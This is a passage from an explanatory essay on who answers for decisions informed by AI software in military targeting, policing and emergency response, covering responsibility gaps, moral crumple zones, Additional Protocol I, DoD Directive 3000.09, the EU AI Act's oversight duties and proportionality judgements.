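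### Replies to the argument

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act but cannot fully answer for their actions, and whose commanders do not fully control them. Simpson and Müller (2016) reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are undoubtedly responsible for the killings by children whom the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Handing a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligence, like letting a learner drive alone.

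By the same reasoning, a police chief who introduces face-matching software without asking how often it is wrong is to blame for some of the wrongful arrests that follow. She could reply that she had no idea it would pick out this particular man, and philosophers disagree about whether foresight has to be that specific. Some hold that she would have had to expect that this man might be wrongly arrested, while others think it enough that she expected someone might be. On the looser view, which seems closer to how we ordinarily judge carelessness, she has no excuse. Much of the dispute about responsibility gaps depends on this question, because someone usually foresaw errors in general even when nobody foresaw the one that caused the harm.

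Sometimes harm happens even though everyone was careful. Simpson and Müller compare this to the collapse of a bridge. If someone drove a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge fell in a once-in-300-years flood, it may be nobody's fault, because building it to survive such a flood would have wasted money that others needed more. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level".

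Sometimes a single case cannot show whether a product meets its tolerance level. If the accepted limit for hallucinations from a malaria drug is one patient in a thousand, someone has to count the cases across many patients to know whether the drug exceeds it. Simpson and Müller hold that the company remains responsible for a product it knows can cause harm, even where it does not deserve blame. They accept that no one will be to blame for some of the harm autonomous weapons cause, but they think it matters more whether the weapons distribute risk fairly.

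A single wrong face match likewise does not show that the software is unfit for use. However, a police force can rely on this excuse only if it sets a limit on wrong matches in advance and counts them. The comparison with a bridge is also weak because the people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas an innocent man gets little from the search that leads the police to his door. An arrest, unlike a flood, is also someone's decision, so a detective may still be wrong to act on a match without checking it, even if the software's error rate is tolerable.

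Another reply is that people can close the responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot goes on to do. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, rejects the idea that a commander can take on blame and punishment in this way. He argues that people can instead make themselves answerable, much as they can give permission by consenting, though he admits that even this may have limited effect. Kiener's version is more convincing, because a general can promise to explain what happened but cannot make herself guilty by promising. Her promise is also worth little if she cannot find out what happened, and if she cannot stop the system, the army has only chosen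 a scapegoat in advance.

It is also doubtful that much of this is new. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that nobody seems accountable for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s that gave six patients massive overdoses because of a fault in its software. The software did not learn, but responsibility was still unclear because so many programmers and executives were involved. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the usual problem with AI is an abundance of responsible people rather than a lack of them. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost between officials and machines. They attribute these to how people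 design institutions and deny that AI makes them inevitable.

This is the most useful of the replies, since an organisation can change its own structure more easily than it can change how machine learning works. But having twelve responsible people does little to help the man in the cell if each refers him to the next. Veluwenkamp (2022) notes that even if responsibility gaps do not exist, it still matters that the right person has the kind of control that responsibility requires.

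### When not knowing is itself a fault

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. The philosopher Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for something a person does, or fails to do, that leaves them unaware that their later conduct is wrong. John's benighting act might have been throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or walking past a sign above the button saying it started the treadmill.

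Deciding when a benighting act deserves blame is harder. If John did not realise that throwing away the booklet was wrong, he was ignorant then too, and blaming him requires an earlier fault that explains that ignorance. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen apply the same reasoning to each earlier fault and conclude that blame must always trace back to something a person did while fully aware that it was wrong. Such acts are rare, so most people who do wrong in ignorance would escape blame, including officials who never thought to ask.

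William FitzPatrick ends the regress sooner. He counts ignorance as culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of a vice such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity. Neil Levy objects that overconfident people see no reason to inquire, so it is not reasonable to expect them to. This objection has some force for a private individual, but much less for a superintendent whose employer has told her in writing to find out the software's error rate before she signs for it. The instruction gives her a reason to ask even if she is overconfident.

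Accepting a job can also be a benighting act, one that leaves a person ignorant when she later has to decide. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven proposes that computer users and IT professionals have a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure they are able to fulfil their other duties. Suppose an inspector agrees to approve 60 face matches in an eight-hour shift, though checking each one properly takes 20 minutes. She has taken on 20 hours of work, so she will have to approve most of the matches without knowing whether they are sound. If she approves a wrong one, she sincerely doesn't know it is wrong, but her ignorance results from a workload she agreed to.

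How much she is to blame for this depends on whether she could see the problem, complain about it and refuse the work without intolerable consequences. A probationary constable whose sergeant ordered her to the desk could hardly do any of this, but the superintendent who set the quota could easily have done the sum. The people to blame for not knowing therefore tend to rank above the person who clicked.

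### Moral crumple zones

In practice, blame often moves the other way. Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when they are blamed for the failure of a complex system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas an operator who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks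 about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the sequence and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show. Within days the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that prosecutors might charge the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. The driver may well deserve blame, but so may the people who disabled the emergency braking and relied on a bored employee to brake instead.

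The operators of the Therac-25 largely escaped this treatment. By the time the press reported the overdoses, almost two years after the first one, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. That is a strong reason to decide who answers for what before an accident happens.

Nominal control creates a moral crumple zone by design. A captain who sees only a score and a button cannot protect the families in the warehouse, but she is easy to blame for their deaths because her name is in the log. If her superiors discipline her and consider the matter closed, the next captain will get the same screen and quota.

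### Allocating responsibility in advance

An organisation can prevent much of this by filling in one sheet for each kind of decision its software informs. Opening an inquiry into someone and arresting them need separate sheets, because a mistaken arrest does far more harm than a mistaken inquiry. Each sheet names the people who answer for the data, the settings, the pace of work, the approval, and the order to use the system at all. Beside each name, it lists what that person must know and what they have the authority to change. Each person signs only if they agree that this authority is enough, and the system stays off until everyone has signed. The organisation must fill in a new sheet when it gets a new version of the software or a new person takes one of the posts.

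Consider an invented robbery unit that compares frames from shop cameras with a database of custody photographs. Its sheet for arrests might look like this:

| Part of the decision | Who answers | What they must know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Records manager | How old the photographs are and how often names are wrong | Correct or remove records, and block searches of unchecked ones |
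| Settings | Technical lead | How errors change with picture quality and the score required | Set the minimum quality and score, and refuse an update |
| Pace | Unit inspector | How long a proper check takes | Limit the matches each detective receives, and close the queue |
| Approval | Detective sergeant | What evidence there is besides the match | Demand more evidence, wait, or refuse the arrest |
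| Order to use the system | Assistant chief | The total of wrong matches and wrongful arrests | Suspend the system the same day |

The inspector refuses to sign because headquarters expects her unit to clear 40 matches a week, her detectives can properly check only 15, and she has no authority to change the target. The assistant chief can lower the target, find more detectives or sign for the target herself. She lowers it to 15. If she had kept it at 40 and signed for it, the detectives would have been just as rushed, but nobody could later have blamed the sergeant for the rush.

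Three months later the unit arrests the wrong man. A clerk had filed someone else's photograph under his name, and the sergeant approved the arrest although the robber in the footage had a tattooed hand and the suspect did not. The assistant chief has to meet the man and explain what happened, so that he does not have to work out whom in the unit to ask. The others have to explain their parts to the assistant chief. The records manager shows that she had asked for staff to check old files and the assistant chief had refused, so the assistant chief has to explain that part. The sergeant had the footage, enough time and the power to refuse the arrest, so the bad record does not excuse him for ignoring the missing tattoo.

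## Finding out what the law requires of the human

The robbery unit's sheet shows who answers to whom within the force, but a unit could complete it and still break the law. Legal requirements for the person who decides vary with the setting, and they also differ in kind. Some rules require only that a person take part in the decision. Some require that the person be able to understand a recommendation and refuse it. Others require a result, such as a properly verified target, and leave open how people and machines achieve it. An organisation that mistakes the second kind of rule for the first will think it has complied once it puts someone at a screen, even if that person cannot understand or refuse the recommendations.

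### Verifying a target in war

The central treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that, as far as feasible, avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the attack would be disproportionate. Article 50 adds that if they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified it. The US accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

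None of these articles mentions software or reviewers. The result that the duty to verify requires is a check as thorough as the circumstances allowed, not a correct answer. When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable at the time, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. An officer who relies on AI therefore breaks the rule if she could have checked and did not, but not merely because the software was wrong.

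Whether the captain did enough to verify the warehouse depends largely on what else she could have looked at. If a drone was free that afternoon, she did not do everything feasible when she approved a strike based on a nine-week-old image. If she had no drone and no time, the question becomes whether her superiors met the duty, which also binds those who plan attacks. They gave her thirty nominations to clear before midnight, and it would be perverse if they could reduce the duty to verify by overloading the person who carries it out. Britain also declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. If an army takes this authority away from its captains, the duty remains with whoever still has the authority. The score of 93 per cent does not settle the matter, because the protocol does not define doubt as a percentage.

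Bad information can excuse the individuals who act on it. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers mistook the building for a Yugoslav procurement agency. The databases that might have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets. But it did not think the aircrew should be held responsible for being given the wrong target, or senior leaders for wrong information from another agency, and it recommended no investigation. The United States paid China compensation. Software that nominates targets is part of the information system the committee described, so commanders have to make sure it is sound before anyone relies on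 it.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 in light of the duty of precaution. They argue that the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which may exclude people from legally significant decisions. One danger is that a single system both proposes the target and supplies all the evidence for it. An officer who rereads that evidence confirms the software's output but does little to verify the target.

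The same duty can also be a reason to use AI. If an army has software that would have spotted the cooking fires in the warehouse yard, running it may be one of the feasible precautions, and an officer who left it off out of distrust would have to justify that decision.

### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive requires that they have this ability, but it does not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief. Other orders sometimes do. DiNapoli quotes a colonel working on defences against small drones, who told reporters in 2021 that "we don't have the authority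 to have a human out of the loop". That limit came from the rules of engagement, the orders about when troops may use force, which can be stricter than the directive. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision.

In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover decision support, because it applies only to weapon systems, and software that analyses intelligence and ranks targets is not a weapon. They think policymakers have left such software alone because they assume it preserves human judgement, when it actually narrows the options before a person sees them.

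The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out potential targets to an operator, provided the operator selects which to engage. The directive therefore covers a targeting aid inside a missile battery, but not a program that does much the same work in a headquarters. The general law of war applies to both, but the directive's requirements for design, testing and training apply only to the aid in the battery.

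Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. For each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, the chain of command would name one accountable individual. Operators would carefully review every such target at each stage, the system would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the system as a "means or method of warfare". Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges parties to check whether new weapons, means or methods would be lawful, but it is disputed whether decision support counts as one. The operators' review is the weakest of these proposals, because "carefully" doesn't specify what they must do, and an operator with seconds per target can't do much checking. To have much force, the rule would need to set a minimum time for each review or list the evidence to be checked.

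On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum, known as NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned against a revision that cut testing short or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the old version doesn't cover. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The 90 days ran out in early September, so anyone who works under the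 directive should check which version is in force, and check again after each yearly review.

Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reports that the memorandum also revokes Biden-era guardrails and orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, though it allows narrow waivers. A supplier's terms of use are therefore a weak guarantee of human control.

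Congress may provide a firmer one through a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. The bill would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from policy into statute and spell out what it involves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human supervision and intervention, give their controllers adequate data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These rules would require that people be able to control the systems, and the records would let someone check whether they could. But the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds, and it binds nobody unless Congress passes it.

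### Allied policies and the UN talks

British policy uses two similar-sounding phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from the British defence ministry's 2024 rules on AI (JSP 936) and "meaningful human control" from the broader 2022 policy behind those rules. The 2022 policy seeks this control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising the system live or setting its limits beforehand. Britain thus requires that people be able to control the system but does not say when they must exercise that control. NATO's 2021 principles call for appropriate levels of judgement and care and for clear human responsibility.

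The word "appropriate" is the weak point of all these texts. There is good reason to use it, since a missile defence crew and a planning staff need different kinds of control, and a single detailed rule would suit neither. But someone has to decide what is appropriate for a particular system, and unless that decision is written down, an inspector has nothing to compare the practice with.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is a little more concrete. It covers decision support as well as weapons. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and people who use these systems or approve their use should have enough training to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It is sensible to expect this ability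 of them, but the declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. At the review conference in November 2026, a group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for a binding protocol. JURIST reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

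In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes from a treaty supporter's point of view how the wording of the text became weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The experts will draft in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding.

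The talks have therefore added no new legal duty for the person who decides. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might have added none for the captain, since her software does not engage targets. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

### Policing and emergencies in the European Union

Since 2018, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors, has forbidden decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National law can authorise exceptions, but only with safeguards that include at least the right to obtain human intervention.

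Read literally, the rule is satisfied if a detective glances at a face match before the arrest, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Regulators and courts have tried to close this loophole, mostly under the parallel rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers civilian uses. European data protection authorities advised that a token gesture does not count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it. If courts apply the same reasoning to police, a match that detectives nearly always follow could count as an automated decision even though they sign off on it.

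Some lawmakers have written the stricter reading into law. Britain, which kept its own version of the rule after leaving the EU, changed it in 2025 so that a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when public agencies use face recognition for decisions with legal effects, and defines this as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision.

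The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for what it classes as high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
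- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these requirements are the clearest legal demand in any of the three settings that the overseer have particular abilities, and they resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. They neither require a person to approve each output nor guarantee a correct decision. The law also treats awareness of automation bias as a remedy, but whether awareness reduces the bias is an empirical question.

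Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a database. No one may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The preamble allows the system's own log to serve as the record of both checks, so the second check need not add much delay. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are the obvious users of such searches, so the exception could cover most cases. Even where the rule applies, two officers who look at the same two photographs may well make the same mistake.

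A separate safeguard in Article 26 has no such exception. When police search recorded footage for a face, they may not base any decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output. If the robbery unit's sergeant worked in the EU, this would matter more to him than the second signature, because he would need some ground for the arrest besides the match.

The Act also classes as high-risk systems that evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. The coordinator with six teams is probably covered if her software ranks the sites for search. If it only marks the damage, the supplier could argue that it just does preparatory work for her assessment, which may exempt it. When the Act applies, she must be able to overrule the ranking, but nobody has to countersign her choice. That seems the right balance, given how little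 time people under rubble have.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on how a system is used, regardless of who owns it. If an army lends its image-analysis software to a rescue service after an earthquake, the Act applies to that use, according to the preamble, even if it is temporary, and the rescue service must ensure that the software complies.

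Not all of this applies yet. The limits on live face recognition by police took effect in February 2025. The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In March 2026 the Parliament and the member states' governments each backed 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. That is the sensible date to plan for, though organisations should check it in the current consolidated text of the Act. As adopted, the Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Until the new duties begin, the 2018 rule on solely automated decisions remains the main one for police.

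### The case against oversight duties, and for them

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they do harm. He argues first that people cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and neither explanations nor reminders to use discretion reliably help. He also argues that when governments respond to worries about faulty systems by promising checks that humans cannot perform, they make those systems look safe enough to adopt. When a system fails, the overseer becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame in place of the agency and the vendor.

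Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Green does not want the software to run without people.

Defenders of oversight duties can accept much of his evidence, because catching errors is only one of the things a human does. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several others, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with respect, and slowing down a process that ought to be slow. They fault lawmakers for inserting a human without deciding which of these jobs the human should do. A man under arrest also needs somebody with the power to release him, even if that officer is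 no better than the software at comparing faces. Repealing the oversight duty would leave the bad system in place and take away one of his grounds for challenging it.

The dispute depends on whether agencies would reject more bad systems if they could not point to a human reviewer. Green assumes they would at least face harder questions. That is plausible for a city council debating face recognition in public, but less so for an army at war, which may go ahead with fewer checks. His criticism seems strongest against rules that require only that a human be present, because an agency can satisfy them with a person who changes nothing. It is weaker against a duty like the one in Article 14, under which a court could find that the overseer never had a real chance to disagree.

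Even so, the AI Act does not require the proof that Green wants. Before a public body uses most high-risk systems, it must assess their effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the human oversight, but it does not have to include evidence that the oversight works. Police forces also register their systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see, so the people most likely to object may not know about them.

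## Choosing which judgements to keep with people

An arrest or an attack follows many smaller judgements, and an organisation can hand some of these to software and leave the rest to people. Laws on human oversight, however, mostly treat a decision as a single thing that a person either makes or does not. Suppose an army is considering whether to bomb a workshop where the enemy repairs tanks, next door to a bakery.

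| Part of the decision | For the workshop | What the army may lose if software does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collecting drone video, phone intercepts and reports from people nearby | Anything that nobody recorded in a form the software can read |
| Classifying | Deciding that the building is a tank workshop, and that the law permits an attack on it | Little on the first point if the software is accurate, but the second is a legal judgement |
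| Predicting | Estimating how many civilians would die and how many tanks would stay out of action | Little, if the software is accurate and shows how uncertain it is |
| Weighing | Judging whether that harm is excessive for that advantage | The judgement that the law demands |
| Choosing | Bombing now, waiting, using another weapon or leaving the workshop alone | The options that the software does not offer |
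| Acting | Releasing the bomb or calling it off | The last chance to notice that something has changed |

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, also separates the legal part of classification from the rest, using Israel's reported Lavender system as an example. This is useful because software may identify members of a group very accurately even if the lawyers were wrong to treat every member as a lawful target.

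A single product often covers most of the table. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), describes systems that do everything from taking in data to automating the orders that carry out a decision. For an officer who directs a corps's artillery, such a system might report likely threats, assign each a priority and suggest which units should fire. Those priorities depend on somebody's earlier decision about how much a threat to a supply road matters compared with a threat to a platoon, and the officer working down the list may not know who made it.

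### What a proportionality estimate leaves open

Software can do much of the arithmetic for a proportionality assessment, and may well do it better than an officer could. It can count the bakery's customers at each hour, model how far the bomb's fragments would fly, and calculate that a strike would kill four civilians on average.

The average can still mislead. An expected four deaths may mean that four people live upstairs and would almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that 40 people are sheltering in the cellar (0.1 × 40 = 4). In the second case, a commander has a much stronger reason to send someone to look first. The law also counts injuries and damage to civilian property, so an estimate of deaths alone leaves out part of the harm.

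Whether four deaths are excessive depends on the military value of the strike. They might not be if the workshop is about to return 30 tanks to a battle, but they surely would be if it holds one broken truck. People can count the dead after the strike to check the estimate, but the count won't show whether the deaths were excessive. A model trained on past approvals would learn to predict what commanders had approved, including attacks they should have refused.

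The usual legal standard for proportionality is what a reasonable commander would have decided in good faith with the information available at the time. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that absolute numbers fixed in advance cannot settle whether an attack meets it. Drawing on conversations with senior military lawyers, she adds that the assessment is meant to be difficult because so much is at stake. Commanders disagree, and a formula would have the advantage of treating similar cases alike. But someone would still have to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a tank could justify, and would be making that judgement for every attack in advance, without knowing the circumstances of any of them.

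Armed forces have come close to such a formula. The United States and some of its allies have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which an attack may go ahead without approval from higher up. This is a sensible rule about who decides, but staff may come to treat it as a rule about what is excessive, so that any attack below the cut-off counts as proportionate whatever the target. Dorsey quotes an operator who told the magazine *+972* that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist", and that Israeli forces in Gaza could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, even if 20 civilians would die.

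Even without a cut-off, a commander may rely on a number on a screen instead of weighing the harm against the military advantage. People tend to adjust their judgements from the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If staff show the commander an estimate of four deaths while they are comparing weapons, she may keep thinking in terms of four after a new report mentions a school class at the bakery. Dorsey also warns that commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations may lose the skill of weighing for themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a broader danger, that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as states accept probabilities in place of legal assessments. These risks are plausible but have not been measured. An easy precaution is for the commander to write down what destroying the workshop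 would achieve, and how much harm that could justify, before she sees the estimate.

### Options that never reach the screen

A commander can weigh only the options she knows about. In summer 2025, the US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH 2, in which software helped match weapons to targets. According to the US Department of War (the Pentagon), two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

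Nobody can compare some 300 solutions per problem, so the commander will see only the top of a ranking. The ranking depends on how much weight its designers gave to factors such as fuel or the risk to people in the street. Because the task was to match a weapon to a target, every solution is a way of attacking the target, and leaving it alone will not be on the list. Similarly, a face search returns only people in the database, so a detective who looks through the results will never find a robber whom the police have not yet photographed.

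A reviewer can in principle think of the missing option or refuse them all, though participants in the delivery-drone experiment seldom refused. Refusing may be harder still in a headquarters, where, as Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) suggests, an officer who disagrees with a high-confidence recommendation can look reckless, and one who delays can look incompetent. Designers can make refusal easier by always listing "wait" and "do nothing", with estimates of what would follow from each, so that an officer who waits is choosing one of the options instead of rejecting the system's advice.

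### The case for delegating more

People often weigh things badly even when nobody interferes. They get tired and frightened, and they overlook things. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that software can process more information without needing sleep or suffering from stress. They list mistakes that people have made without such software, including the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Software that compares every target with a map of protected buildings could prevent some mistakes like these, though the map would have to be more up to date than the databases were in 1999.

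Software can also be easier to correct than people. In one case in DASH 2, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The ICRC reports the argument that quicker and wider analysis can help armed forces comply with the law, and Dorsey, who is mostly critical, accepts that this sometimes happens. If software predicts civilian deaths more accurately than officers do, it would be hard to defend leaving the predictions to officers just to keep the task human, because the army will kill people it could have spared.

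The next experiment, DASH 3, seems to strengthen this case. The Air Force held it in Las Vegas in autumn 2025 and published the results in January 2026. Six companies and an in-house team supplied the tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets about missiles and jammers. They then had to plan responses to simulated problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting navy ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, Henley reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid.

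The comparison favoured the software in several ways, as Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to work with unclassified imitations of their usual data, whereas the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The comparison also set the score of the best of several tools, 97 per cent, against a figure for the human plans in general, 48 per cent.

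The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added airfield closures and delays by hand. Software had got weather wrong before. In DASH 2, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans were not viable. A general gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for use, and that drawing up such plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order that troops can carry out.

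These are good reasons not to quote the two percentages as a general score for people and machines, but they give little reason to expect people to stay ahead. Real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and AI has improved quickly since the experiment. The case for human judgement should not depend on software planning badly. More importantly, the experiment measured whether plans were viable and tactically valid, and a plan could be both even if its aim was not worth the deaths it would cause. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes Ohlund as saying that the programme is moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must "make decisions when there is no perfect answer". A score of 97 per cent would be hard to interpret for such problems.

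### When every target is lawful

Shany and Shereshevsky (2026) write in *Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War* that decision-support software could make wars more destructive even if it nominated only lawful targets. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armies leave many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they cannot find and process any more. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the law implicitly relies on this restraint, and that decision support removes much of the technological limit behind it.

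Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a targeting process led by people, which might identify 100 lawful targets a year, with an AI system that could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the army attacks every target and each attack kills two civilians on average, civilian deaths rise from 200 a year to 36,500. If each attack is proportionate, all of them are still lawful, because the rule of proportionality compares harm with advantage one attack at a time.

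The figures are invented, but the change in capacity is real. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in an American corps using the Maven system did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. It is less certain that this erodes restraint. Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without such systems. The supply of aircraft and bombs also limits how many targets an army can attack. A longer target list could even help civilians if commanders used it to find a workshop with no bakery next door, rather than trying to attack everything on it.

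Shany and Shereshevsky consider tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision support. The law could presume such a strike unlawful if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow it only against high-value targets. The threshold would bring back the kind of number that worries Dorsey, but it would be used only to forbid attacks. A strike below it would still need a judgement that the harm was not excessive. Shereshevsky concedes that it would be difficult to define a high-value target, and that the enemy might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

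British targeting doctrine already includes restraint in its procedure. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that a legal adviser deals with "could we?", meaning whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser deals with "should we?" A lawful strike may still anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need, split an alliance, or lose the trust of local people. If people on that street told the army about the workshop, bombing it could lose the army intelligence worth more than the tanks.

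There is no fixed rule for answering the second question, and it is easier to drop than the first when targets arrive quickly. At 100 targets a year, a policy adviser has more than three days for each, but at 50 a day, a ten-hour shift allows 12 minutes. Summers wants allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate these systems, which judgements should remain human. That seems wise, because an army that has come to depend on 50 targets a day will be reluctant to slow down.

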